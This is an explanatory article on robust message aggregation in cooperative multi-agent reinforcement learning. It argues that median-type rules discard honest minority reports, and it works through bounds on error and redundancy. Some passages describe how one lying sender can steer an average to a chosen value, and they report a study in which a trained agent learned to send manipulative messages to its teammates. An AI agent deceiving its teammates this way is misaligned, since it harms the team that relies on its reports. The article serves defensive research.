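# Why median-based message aggregation presumes that honest teammates send similar messages

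## Why receivers take the median of their teammates' messages

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, cars or video game players, learn by trial and error to act as a team, and all of them earn the same reward. Usually no agent sees the whole situation, so teammates send each other messages, and each receiver has to combine the messages it gets into something it can act on. The simplest way is to average them, but a single false message can move an average to any value. Designers who worry about faulty or hostile teammates therefore often replace the average with a median or a related rule. They borrowed these rules from fields in which honest messages resemble one another, but honest teammates who see different parts of the situation may send very different messages.

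### Teams, partial views and messages

Such a team is usually modeled as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines this as a process in which the world is in some state s at each step, and each agent i receives its own observation oᵢ and chooses an action based on what it has observed so far. The team then receives one reward, which depends on the state and all the agents' actions together. Partial observability means that oᵢ does not, in general, reveal s. Each agent has its own set of possible observations, so the model doesn't require two agents to see the same thing, or even the same kind of thing.

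Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, use an example to explain why partial views are a problem. If two different states look identical to an agent, it may act the same way in both, even if the best actions differ, and knowing the best policy would not help it. They note that partial views are common in robotics and driving, where sensors miss part of what matters.

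Agents communicate because a teammate standing somewhere else may be able to tell the two states apart. Amato notes that if messages are instant and noiseless and sending them carries no penalty, agents do best by sharing their observations at every step, and the team can then plan as if it were a single agent. This result assumes that teammates are truthful. Sharing everything is also rarely tractable, so real systems differ in what agents send, when and to whom.

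A message can be a coordinate, such as the position of an obstacle, or a single sensor reading. It can be a learned vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an observation and that a person usually cannot read. It can also be a model update, a proposed change to the parameters of a model that several machines train together. One system may use more than one kind. In *IntNet* (2026), a framework for cooperative driving, cars first share their current observations and then the intentions they predict for themselves over the next moments. In every case the receiver gets n messages x₁, …, xₙ, each a vector of d numbers, where d is 1 for a distance in metres and the number of model parameters for a model update.

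### What one false message does to an average

Averaging is a long-standing way to combine teammates' messages, and it is often good enough when those teammates are honest. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) contrasts simple averaging, which weights all messages equally, with attention, in which agents learn how much weight to give each message. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compared the two in three StarCraft combat scenarios. Averaging matched attention in two of them, provided that messages could pass through enough teammates. Attention did better in the hardest scenario, and in all three when messages travelled only one hop.

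A car receives reports of the clear distance ahead from eight teammates. Seven report 40 m, and one liar reports 4,000 m. The mean is (7 × 40 + 4,000) / 8 = 535 m, and a car that acts on it could crash.

The liar can also choose the exact result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one such sender can set any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights to any value. To make a plain average of n messages equal U, the liar sends nU minus the sum of the other messages. If it wants the car to conclude that the road is clear for 100 m, it sends 8 × 100 − 280 = 520 m, which looks far less absurd than 4,000 m.

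Attention does not obviously solve the problem. In TarMAC, a 2019 system that Amato describes, each message carries a signature, and the receiver weights the message by comparing that signature with its own query. A lying teammate also writes its own signature, so it can look for one that gets a high weight.

In this literature, an adversarial sender is one that may transmit anything, whether through malice, compromise or fault. It is commonly called a Byzantine sender, after work on unreliable computers by Lamport and colleagues in 1982. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that Byzantine machines may know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and may collude. An honest sender follows the team's protocol in reporting what it observes, even if its report is unusual.

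An agent can learn to deceive its teammates without being programmed to. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team whose agents encoded their own observations as vectors and combined them with their neighbours' vectors. They then froze the team's policies and replaced one member with an agent trained to maximise only its own return. In tasks where agents competed for a limited pool of reward, this agent learned to send manipulative messages and significantly outperformed the cooperative agents.

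### The mean and four rules that resist a liar

A robust aggregation rule combines messages so that a few adversarial ones can shift the result only by a bounded amount. The designer has to assume a maximum number of adversarial senders, f. The term "median-type rules" covers the four rules below, which all favour values close to most of the others.

The mean is the baseline:

(x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

It ignores no message, however far-fetched.

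The coordinate-wise median, in the definition of Yin and colleagues, takes the ordinary median separately for each coordinate k:

median of x₁(k), …, xₙ(k)

With an even number of messages, the median of each coordinate is the midpoint of the two middle values. The median ignores how far the outer values lie from the middle. It also treats each coordinate separately, so it can return a message that nobody sent. For example, the median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0).

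The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. In the version that Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, give, the receiver deletes the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the rest:

(sum of the n − 2f values that remain) / (n − 2f)

It ignores 2f values in every coordinate, whether or not anyone has lied.

The geometric median treats each message as a single point in space. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, define it as

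the point y that minimises ‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Squaring the distances would give back the mean. Without the squares, a remote message pulls on the result no harder than a near one, so the rule ignores how far away a message lies and uses only its direction.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one of the messages and returns it unchanged. An obvious way to pick would be to take the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two liars can defeat that. One sends a huge value, which drags the centre of all the messages far from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that centre and wins. Krum therefore scores each message only against its near neighbours:

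score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f messages xⱼ nearest to xᵢ, counting xᵢ itself

and returns the message with the lowest score. This is the slightly adapted form in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023); the original counts n − f − 2 neighbours besides xᵢ. Having chosen a winner, Krum ignores whatever the other n − 1 messages contain. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring messages instead. Practitioners tend to prefer it, although the first proof that it is robust came only with Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

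With f = 1, all four robust rules return 40 m on the eight reported distances. The two middle values are both 40, so the median is 40, and in one dimension the geometric median is the same as the median. Trimming removes the 4,000 and one of the 40s, leaving only 40s to average. Krum gives each honest message a score of 0 and the liar's a score of about 94 million, so it selects an honest message.

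Real sensors are noisy, so honest cars' reports differ. Suppose seven honest cars report 38, 39, 39, 40, 41, 41 and 42 m. Whatever number an eighth car sends, the median stays between 39.5 and 40.5 m. This interval is narrower when the honest reports around the middle are closer together.

### Why fewer than half of the senders may be adversarial

Suppose four of the eight cars report 40 m and four report 4,000 m. Either group could be the honest one. The receiver gets the same eight numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers gives the same answer, and that answer is badly wrong in at least one case. The dishonest cars can make the error arbitrarily large by sending a more extreme number.

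This is why every robust rule requires an honest majority, n > 2f. Bareilles and colleagues state the general result that a rule's error can stay within some fixed multiple of the disagreement among honest senders only if n − 2f is positive. With eight messages, f can be at most 3.

For single numbers, the condition n > 2f also guarantees that the median lies between values that honest senders proposed, as Blanchard and colleagues observe. The median could exceed every honest value only if at least half of the messages did, but only liars could send those messages, and they make up less than half of the senders.

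The geometric median has a similar guarantee, which weakens as the share of adversarial messages grows. By a lemma of Chen and colleagues, if a share α of the messages is adversarial and all the rest lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − α) / (1 − 2α) times r of that point. This factor is about 2.3 when one message in eight is adversarial and 5 when three in eight are, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

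The original Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates only two liars among eight. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that a small change to Krum achieves the best possible threshold, f < n/2.

### Where the rules came from

Statisticians were the first to work on estimating a quantity from data that contain outliers. Their field is called robust statistics, and the median is its oldest tool.

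Engineers of fault-tolerant networks met it next in the problem of consensus, where many nodes must agree on a value even though some of them misbehave. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information*, gave a protocol close to the trimmed mean. Each node sorts its neighbours' values, discards up to f that are larger than its own and up to f that are smaller, and moves towards a weighted combination of the rest. They justify this with the example of a large sensor network in which all the correct measurements fall within some range. If that range is small, they argue, any value inside it is a reasonable estimate, so their justification depends largely on the correct measurements being similar.

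Distributed training came last. Many machines compute updates to one model, and a server combines them. From 2017 onwards, Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise rules replaced the server's average. The same approach has since been applied to learning agents. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026), agents jointly learn the value of each action in each state, and a server combines one number from each agent. The server uses a trimming rule because even a small fraction of corrupted numbers can bias an ordinary average arbitrarily. The guarantee for that rule assumes that the numbers from honest agents are independent and have the same mean.

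The assumption that honest messages are similar suits model updates much better than observations. In the setting of Blanchard and colleagues, each honest machine draws its examples at random from the same data, so every honest update is a noisy estimate of one true gradient (the direction in which the model should change). With larger batches of examples, the noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size and the honest messages become more similar. When machines hold different data, their updates can also differ in ways that larger batches don't remove, but the aim is still to train one model for all of them.

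An observation depends on where the observer is and what sensor it uses. A better camera reduces the noise in what a car sees, but the car still can't see around the next corner, and looking longer won't make its report match that of a teammate who is already there. A designer who takes a median-type rule meant for updates and applies it to observations is therefore still assuming that honest messages are similar, which may not be true of observations.

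### When honest messages differ

Observation heterogeneity is the name for differences between honest messages that arise because senders have different positions, sensors, roles or data.

The most obvious reason honest teammates send different messages is that they are in different positions. Suppose eight cars approach a crossing, and a parked van hides a child from seven of them. Those seven report 40 m of clear road. The eighth, level with the van, sees the child step out and reports 4 m. All eight are honest, but with f = 1 the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return 40 m, as they did when the eighth car was lying.

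A teammate's role can have the same effect. Suppose a team of eight robots inspects a factory, and each one sends a danger score between 0 and 1. Seven carry cameras, see nothing wrong and send 0.1. The eighth, assigned to sample the air, detects a gas leak and sends 0.9, but the median is still 0.1.

In both cases the eighth sender is an honest minority, because its report is correct but differs from what most senders report. The honest-majority requirement does not protect it, since most senders can be honest without having been in a position to observe the child or the gas.

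LeBlanc and colleagues already describe this difficulty in a network of nine nodes, all honest, in two tightly linked groups. One group starts with the value a and the other with the value b. No node has more than two neighbours in the opposite group, so with f = 2, each node discards every value that comes from there. No node ever changes its value, so the network never agrees.

Discarding the odd message kept the car from acting on a report of 4,000 m, but discarding the report of 4 m sends the car towards the child. This leaves open what a receiver should do if the odd message is honest.

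## What a median returns when honest messages differ

A robot is about to drive down a warehouse aisle and asks eight honest teammates how far ahead it is clear. Six report 40 m. The other two can see a fallen beam from where they stand, so they report 5 m.

The mean of the reports is (6 × 40 + 2 × 5) / 8 = 31.25 m, and the median is 40 m. A trimmed mean with f = 2 drops both 5s and two of the 40s, leaving four values that average 40 m. Krum and the geometric median also return 40 m, so these four rules all miss the beam even though every report was honest.

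Assuming only one liar (f = 1) helps a little. The trimmed mean then drops only one of the 5s and returns (5 + 5 × 40) / 6 = 34.2 m, while the median stays at 40 m. A robot that relied on either number would hit the beam. Yet 40 m would be a good answer to some other questions, so its usefulness depends on what the robot needs to learn from the reports.

### Three things a receiver may want

A receiver may need to estimate one quantity that every sender measures with noise, find the average of values that truly differ between senders, or collect all the facts that different senders see.

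Suppose the eight teammates all measure the length of the same aisle. Each report is the true length plus some error, and the median works well. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) notes that the mean and the median of a symmetric distribution coincide, so the median of these reports has no bias if the errors are symmetric. The median can also be more accurate than the mean, even without an attacker, if very large errors are common enough.

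When noise is milder and nobody attacks, median-based rules are less precise than the mean for the same amount of data, as Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*. If the noise is normally distributed and there are many senders, the median needs about 1.57 times as many reports to match the mean's precision. Vlaski and colleagues propose starting from the median and then refining the estimate by giving outlying messages less weight, which keeps the robustness and recovers most of the precision. They tested this in the shared-quantity case, with 32 agents all estimating the same ten coefficients.

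When the receiver wants the average of values that truly differ, such as battery charge across a fleet, the unusual values are part of the answer. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three machines hold the values 1, 2 and 10 and train to find the number with the smallest average squared distance to all three, which is the mean, 4.33. If they follow the median of their gradients, they stop at 2 because the median gradient there is zero, even though the true average gradient is −2.33.

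They prove that this is a general problem. Training with the median is only guaranteed to reach a point where the remaining gradient is about as large as the gap between the expected median and the mean. Earlier proofs avoided the problem by assuming that all machines draw their data from the same distribution, which Chen and colleagues say was meant to keep the median close to the mean.

Collecting more messages does not remove the bias. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) explains that the mean and the median estimate different properties of a population, and that what a trimmed mean estimates can depend on how much it trims. If 600 robots report 40 m and 200 report 5 m, the median is still 40 m and the mean is still 31.25 m.

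Chen and colleagues found that adding random noise to every value before taking the median reduces the bias. If the noise has scale b, the gap between the expected median and the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/b, but the variance of the result grows with b². This can be worthwhile in training, where the noise partly averages out over many small steps, but a robot that has to decide once whether to brake has no further steps over which to average it.

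In the aisle example, six teammates know of no obstacle within 40 m and two know of one at 5 m. The robot needs to know about every obstacle that anyone has seen, so the right answer is the minimum, 5 m. The mean, 31.25 m, is no better than the median, because the robot would reach the beam long before either distance. If each message is instead a list of hazards, with a 1 for each hazard seen, the receiver should take the union, recording a hazard when any honest sender reports it. A coordinate-wise median drops any hazard that fewer than half of the senders saw, so if three senders each see a different one, it returns an empty list.

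*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (2019) presents a rule for this kind of problem. A network of agents tries to work out which of several hypotheses is true, and for any given false hypothesis, only a few agents may have observations that can rule it out. Each agent keeps one belief that it updates only from its own observations, so its neighbours cannot dilute what it has learned. The agents then pass on low beliefs by taking a minimum instead of an average. Once the few informed agents have rejected a hypothesis, the rejection spreads to every agent their messages can reach, whereas a median would stop it at the first receiver where those agents are outnumbered.

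A single false report of 0 m would halt a robot that uses a plain minimum. A designer could switch to a median to guard against this, but the robot would then use the middle reported distance instead of the smallest.

### How far a robust rule can be from the honest mean

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced a standard way to state how wrong a rule can be. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n messages and any set S containing n − f of them,

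‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the messages in S)

where x̄ is the mean of the messages in S. The receiver doesn't know which senders are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set that might be the honest one. When S is the honest set, the average on the right is the honest spread, the variance of the honest messages around their own mean. The squared error is then at most κ times the honest spread. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses the same definition for combining the outputs of several models, so it is not limited to model updates.

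The table below lists proven coefficients and their values for eight messages. The coefficients for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from *Fixing by Mixing*, and those for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues. MultiKrum here averages the n − f messages with the lowest scores.

| Rule | Proved κ | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 1.17 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
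| MultiKrum | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) | 3.0 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Krum | 5.83 × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.8 | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.4 | 9 | 25 |
| Geometric median | 4 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.4 | 9 | 25 |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The rule with the smallest κ in the table isn't necessarily the best choice, because each κ is an upper limit on how badly the rule can do, and the true worst case may be milder. Bareilles and colleagues define κ*, the smallest coefficient that always works, and show that some guarantees researchers had considered tight are loose. For eight messages and two liars, their bounds place κ* between 1 and 8.7 for Krum and between 2 and 5.8 for MultiKrum, so either rule could be better. Every coefficient in the table rises steeply as f approaches half of n, so setting f higher than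 necessary weakens the guarantee considerably.

The aisle reports show where the lower bound comes from. Suppose first that the two 5s are lies. The six honest messages are then all 40 m, so their spread is zero and an (f, κ)-robust rule with f = 2 must return exactly 40 m.

Now suppose that two of the senders who reported 40 m are the liars. The honest messages are four 40s and two 5s, with a mean of 28.33 m. Their spread is

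(4 × 11.67² + 2 × 23.33²) / 6 = 272.2

The receiver has the same eight numbers as before, so the rule still returns 40 m. Its squared error is 11.67² = 136.1, exactly half the honest spread. The ratio f/(n − 2f) = 2/4 is also one half.

Like the median, every rule that is (2, κ)-robust for some finite κ returns 40 m on these messages, so replacing the median with another rule from the table would not bring back the beam. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves a further bound for every learning algorithm, under which differences among honest participants can reduce the tolerable share of liars to below one half.

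The guarantee weakens as honest messages differ more, because κ multiplies the honest spread. Suppose six honest teammates measure the length of an aisle and report 38, 39, 40, 40, 41 and 42 m. Their spread is 1.67. With f = 2, the median's coefficient is 9, which limits the squared error to 15, so the median is within 3.9 m of the honest mean whatever the two liars send.

For the four honest 40s and two honest 5s, the same calculation gives a limit of 49.5 m, which is too loose to be useful because the two kinds of report are only 35 m apart. The trimmed mean's limit of 35 m is little better. Only the honest messages have changed from the first case, since the rule and the number of liars are the same.

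In distributed training, the same product sets a floor on the error. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the squared gradient at the model its algorithm returns is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks with the number of training steps. G² is an upper limit on the spread of the honest gradients. Longer training removes only the second term. Averaging each message with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule, as the paper proposes, lowers κ.

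All of this measures error from the honest mean. That is the right measure for a receiver that wants an average, and a reasonable one when the messages estimate a shared quantity. It doesn't suit a receiver that needs the union of its teammates' facts, because a rule with zero error would return the honest mean, 28.33 m, and the robot would still hit the beam.

### When honest messages take only two values

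The median did as well as any (f, κ)-robust rule could on the six-against-two messages, but it can do worse when the honest senders are almost evenly divided. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an odd number of workers split as evenly as possible between −1 and +1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return −1 or +1. According to the paper, Krum selects a worker to represent the majority, but here no single worker represents the whole group.

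If five of nine workers send −1 and four send +1, the mean is −0.11 and these three rules return −1. If one worker switches from −1 to +1, the mean rises to +0.11, but the three rules now return +1. Although robust rules are meant to limit the influence of any one sender, a single sender in an almost evenly divided team can move the result from one end of the honest range to the other.

The trimmed mean, which Karimireddy and colleagues do not include in their example, behaves differently. With nine workers and f = 2, it drops two values from each end and averages the remaining three −1s and two +1s, which gives −0.2, much closer to the true mean. With f = 4, only one value remains, so the trimmed mean equals the median, −1. A trimmed mean therefore avoids the extreme only if it trims well under half the messages from each end.

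*Fixing by Mixing* adds liars to this example to show that κ for Krum and the two medians cannot become small, however rare liars are. Half of the honest senders hold −1, half hold +1, and every liar sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest spread is 1. All three rules return +1, so their squared error is 1 and their κ must be at least 1. A single liar is enough to cause this. With an odd number of honest senders, the lower bound on κ is slightly smaller, but it never falls below one third.

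The trimmed mean's κ falls towards zero as the share of liars on the team shrinks. With 1,001 senders and one liar, it is at most 0.006, while the median's κ is at least 1. A designer who wants an average and expects few liars therefore has good reason to prefer the trimmed mean.

Suppose three honest teammates in the aisle see the beam and report 5 m, three other honest teammates report 40 m, and two liars also send 40 m. The honest mean is 22.5 m, but the median is 40 m. The median's squared error is 306, which equals the honest spread and is twice the lower bound. The trimmed mean with f = 2 keeps one 5 and three 40s and returns 31.25 m, which is closer to the honest mean but still useless for avoiding the beam.

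### Whether trimming loses information

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that trimming loses less than it appears to in temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating how much reward a team can expect from each state. Their agents all observe the same states but receive different rewards. At each step, an agent collects its neighbours' current parameters, takes a trimmed mean of each coordinate together with its own value, and adjusts the result using its latest reward.

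Trimming f values from each end removes 2f values, of which at least f are honest. Wu and colleagues argue that the agent can still approximate the true mean, because the surviving values contain the information in the discarded ones. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose a liar's value v survives. At most f − 1 liars can then be among the discarded values.
2. The receiver has discarded f values from each end, so at least one honest value lies among those at the top, and at least one among those at the bottom. Call them u and l.
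3. Since v lies between l and u, it equals y × u + (1 − y) × l for some y between 0 and 1.
4. The receiver's trimmed mean is therefore equal to a weighted average of honest values alone, including some that it discarded.

For example, if seven honest teammates report 36, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 and 44 m and one liar sends 40.5 m, a receiver with f = 1 drops 36 and 44 and averages the rest to get 40.08 m. The liar's value equals 0.5625 × 44 + 0.4375 × 36, so this result is a weighted average of all seven honest reports. Their plain mean is 40 m.

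This argument also holds outside temporal-difference learning. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove a version for networks in which each agent has its own objective and discards extreme values from its neighbours. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves the underlying fact for a trimmed mean of single numbers. Any dishonest value that remains after trimming is between the smallest and largest honest values, however extreme the other dishonest values are.

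The algebra is correct, but the receiver does not recover the discarded messages, so it never learns that anyone sent 36 or 44. The value of y depends on the value the liar chose, and it can also be 0 or 1. In the six-against-two example, every surviving value is 40, which equals 1 × 40 + 0 × 5. The result is still a weighted average of honest reports, but the two reports of the beam have zero weight.

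*Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) shows that this gap cannot be closed in general. Each agent has a private cost function, and the team looks for a point that minimises a weighted average of the honest agents' functions. No algorithm can guarantee equal weights when f is above zero. The strongest possible guarantee is a positive weight for all but f of the honest agents. With eight honest agents and f = 2, two may get zero weight. In the aisle example, those are the two who can see the beam.

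A result within the range of the honest messages is good enough when that range is narrow. The range is narrow when the messages are noisy measurements of one quantity, and it becomes narrow in the setting of Wu and colleagues, where the agents exchange parameters repeatedly. They prove that the honest parameters approach one another as the learning steps shrink, provided that the number of values each agent trims from each end is less than a third of the number of its honest neighbours. Even there, the bound on the final error contains a term proportional to the variance of the agents' rewards. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* has a similar term in its error bound. With eight messages and two liars, that term is three times D, where D is the largest amount by which an honest sender's underlying value may differ from the target.

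A wide range can also be acceptable if any value inside it would do. Eight robots choosing where along a corridor to meet need a point that a liar has not moved out of their reach, and any point between two honest proposals will serve. Sundaram and Gharesifard give a similar guarantee that, under certain conditions on the network, their agents end up between the lowest and highest points that honest agents would choose for themselves. They accept this weaker result because another theorem in the same paper shows that if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when everyone is honest, a single liar can steer it to any value without being detected. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes this trade-off as a loss in optimality in exchange for resilience.

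Staying within the honest range is not enough when the right answer lies at one end of it, as it does for the beam, and repeated exchange can make matters worse. Suppose the eight teammates try to agree on one distance using the filtering rule of LeBlanc and colleagues, in which each agent discards up to f values on either side of its own and averages the rest. With f = 2 and equal weights, the six who reported 40 m discard both 5s and stay at 40 m. Each of the two who saw the beam can discard only two of the six 40s, so it moves to (2 × 5 + 4 × 40) / 6 = 28.3 m. After a second round it is at 36.1 m, and after a third at 38.7 m. The team converges on 40 m, which is inside the honest range, and the two teammates who saw the beam also end up reporting a clear aisle.

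## Checking whether an honest minority can be told from an attacker

When six teammates report 40 m of clear aisle and two report a beam at 5 m, the median is 40 m. No formula for combining the eight numbers can determine whether that is a mistake, because the two could be an honest minority or attackers who invented the beam. Telling these cases apart requires a team in which enough members can see each thing that matters, and a designer can check for that before choosing an aggregation rule.

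### The same messages in two different worlds

The argument that showed why liars must be a minority also applies to a minority of liars, once honest messages can differ. Six 40s and two 5s can arise in two worlds:

1. All eight teammates are honest and there is a beam at 5 m, which only two of them can see.
2. The aisle is clear for 40 m, and two liars invent the beam.

A rule that uses only the messages gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

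The size of the error depends on which quantity the receiver is estimating. The honest mean is 31.25 m if the beam is real and 40 m if it isn't, so any estimate of it is off by at least half the difference, 4.375 m, in one of the two cases. The smallest true clearance is 5 m if the beam is real and 40 m if it isn't, so the unavoidable error is 17.5 m. Only the midpoint, 22.5 m, keeps the error that low in both cases, but it is useless in practice because a robot that relies on it still hits a real beam.

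Choosing at random doesn't help. A rule that answers 5 m half the time and 40 m the other half is wrong by 17.5 m on average in both worlds. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* points out that a randomized rule has the same distribution of answers in both worlds, so the same lower bound applies to the larger of its two expected errors.

Taking the median assumes that the two teammates are lying, while taking the minimum assumes that they are honest. The minimum may well be the better choice for a robot, even though a single liar can then halt it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a crash.

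Knowing exactly how many liars there are doesn't help either. Suppose the receiver knows there are two, and the messages are four 40s, two 5s and two 75s. If the 75s are false, the honest mean is 28.33 m, and if the 5s are false, it is 51.67 m. Any answer is off by at least 11.67 m in one of these cases. The square of that error is half the honest spread. This lower bound already applied to (f, κ)-robust rules, but here it applies to every rule that uses only the messages.

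*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* uses a similar construction and shows that it still works even if each sender reports the full probability distribution of its data instead of one number, because an attacker can imitate a full distribution just as well as a single number.

### How large the unavoidable error is in general

Karimireddy and colleagues turned the two-worlds argument into a lower bound for distributed training. Let ζ² be an upper limit on the honest spread of the gradients. For any training algorithm, they prove, there is a team within that limit for which the squared gradient at the final model is at least

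(f/n) × ζ²/4

whereas at the best model it would be zero. In one world of their proof, every machine is honest, but a share f/n of them have data that favour a different model. In the other world, that same share are liars who behave as if they had such data.

The aisle example fits this proof if each teammate's loss for an answer x is half the squared distance between x and its own report. Then f/n is 1/4, and the 35 m gap between the two groups gives ζ² = 306.25. The bound is 19.1, the square of the 4.375 m found above.

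The bound assumes that the algorithm doesn't know who is honest. It holds even for easy training problems, since the proof uses smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions with a single minimum, and it holds however long the algorithm runs. But it is a worst-case bound, so although some team with that much honest spread must have this error, others may have extra structure that lets a receiver do better.

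Allouah and colleagues object that a fixed limit on the spread is often unrealistic. They give an example of two honest machines fitting a straight line, where one machine's gradient equals the model's parameter θ and the other's is always zero. The spread is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore allow the spread to grow with the average honest gradient:

honest spread ≤ G² + B² × ‖average honest gradient‖²

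Under this assumption, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless the share of liars, f/n, is below 1/(2 + B²). If B² is 2, that share must be below one quarter, so a team of eight can tolerate at most one liar.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that their bound can be avoided when G is zero. The average honest gradient is zero at the best model, so if G is zero, the honest gradients have no spread there and each of them is zero too. One model then suits every honest machine, which they argue is typical of models with enough parameters to fit everyone's data. As training approaches that model, the honest gradients become more alike and a liar's gradient stands out more. The error can then shrink to zero, provided that B² is small enough for the share of liars and that the aggregation rule becomes more accurate as the honest messages converge.

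Similarly, a single answer can be consistent with every honest observation. A beam at 5 m is consistent with what all eight teammates saw, because six of them had no view of it. But a clear aisle is also consistent with what those six saw, so a shared answer is useful only if enough honest senders can rule out the alternatives.

### What redundancy requires

A system has redundancy when each fact has enough witnesses, meaning senders placed to observe it, for a receiver to recover the fact even when some of them lie. In *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) list redundancy among the defences for systems that cannot keep intruders out, since the healthy parts can then do the work of the compromised ones.

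Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, state the requirement precisely. Each agent i has a cost function Qᵢ(x), which is low when x fits what the agent knows, and the team wants the x that minimises the honest agents' total cost. The costs are 2f-redundant if

for every group S of n − f agents, and every subgroup of S with at least n − 2f members, the subgroup's total cost has the same minimisers as that of S

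With eight agents and f = 2 liars, any four members of any group of six must lead to the same answer as all six. An algorithm can find the exact honest answer despite f liars if and only if this property holds.

The aisle example fails the test. If the target is the mean, the four teammates who reported 40 m give a mean of 40 m, but including the two who saw the beam lowers it to 28.33 m.

Real measurements contain noise, so even good teams rarely satisfy the redundancy condition exactly. Liu and colleagues define a weaker property, (2f, ε)-redundancy, which allows the answer to change by up to ε when the extra agents drop out. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below the smallest ε for which this property holds, and that one algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 2ε.

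Suppose eight honest teammates measure the length of an aisle as 38, 39, 39, 40, 40, 41, 41 and 42 m. With f = 2, ε is 0.83 m. If six of them instead measure 40 m and two measure 5 m, ε is 11.67 m, so even the best possible guarantee is useless for driving.

The proof of the lower limit again compares two scenarios that the receiver can't tell apart. If dropping some honest agents moves the answer by more than ε, liars can replace them and move the answer equally far in the opposite direction. The receiver then has two groups of n − f agents, either of which could be the honest group. Their answers are more than 2ε apart, so no single answer is within ε of both.

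The algorithm that achieves 2ε considers every group of n − f agents, measures how far the group's answer can move when f more members are removed, and returns the answer that moves least. For eight agents and two attackers, this takes 420 comparisons (28 groups with 15 subgroups each). For 30 agents and five attackers, it takes more than seven billion, and Liu and colleagues themselves call the algorithm impractical.

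Control engineers use a related condition for sensors. Suppose n sensors each measure part of a system's state, and each measurement is a linear function of that state. The system is 2f-sparse observable if any n − 2f of the sensors are enough to determine the whole state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) credits Fawzi and colleagues with proving that a receiver can reconstruct the state despite f corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2f-sparse observable. Liu and colleagues note that this condition is the same as 2f-redundancy for linear measurements without noise.

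To see why the number is n − 2f, suppose two different states, P and Q, produce the same measurements at some n − 2f sensors. Divide the remaining 2f sensors into two groups of f. If the true state is P, the first group can falsely report what it would measure in Q. If the true state is Q, the second group can falsely report what it would measure in P. The receiver gets the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell P from Q.

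If any n − 2f sensors determine the state, the receiver can look for a state consistent with at least n − f of the messages. The true state is, because at least n − f sensors are honest. Any other such state would have to agree with the true one on at least n − 2f sensors, which is impossible because those sensors determine the state.

A sensor can provide evidence about a quantity it doesn't measure directly. For example, a position sensor can be used to check a cart's speed as well as its position, because two position readings reveal the speed.

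An approximate answer may still not be good enough for a safety system. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* examines a monitor that should take over from a learned controller when the state becomes dangerous. Even when the estimate gets worse gradually, the safety guarantee can fail all at once. A car has the same problem if a small error in the estimated distance determines whether it brakes.

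### Asking only the teammates who can sense something

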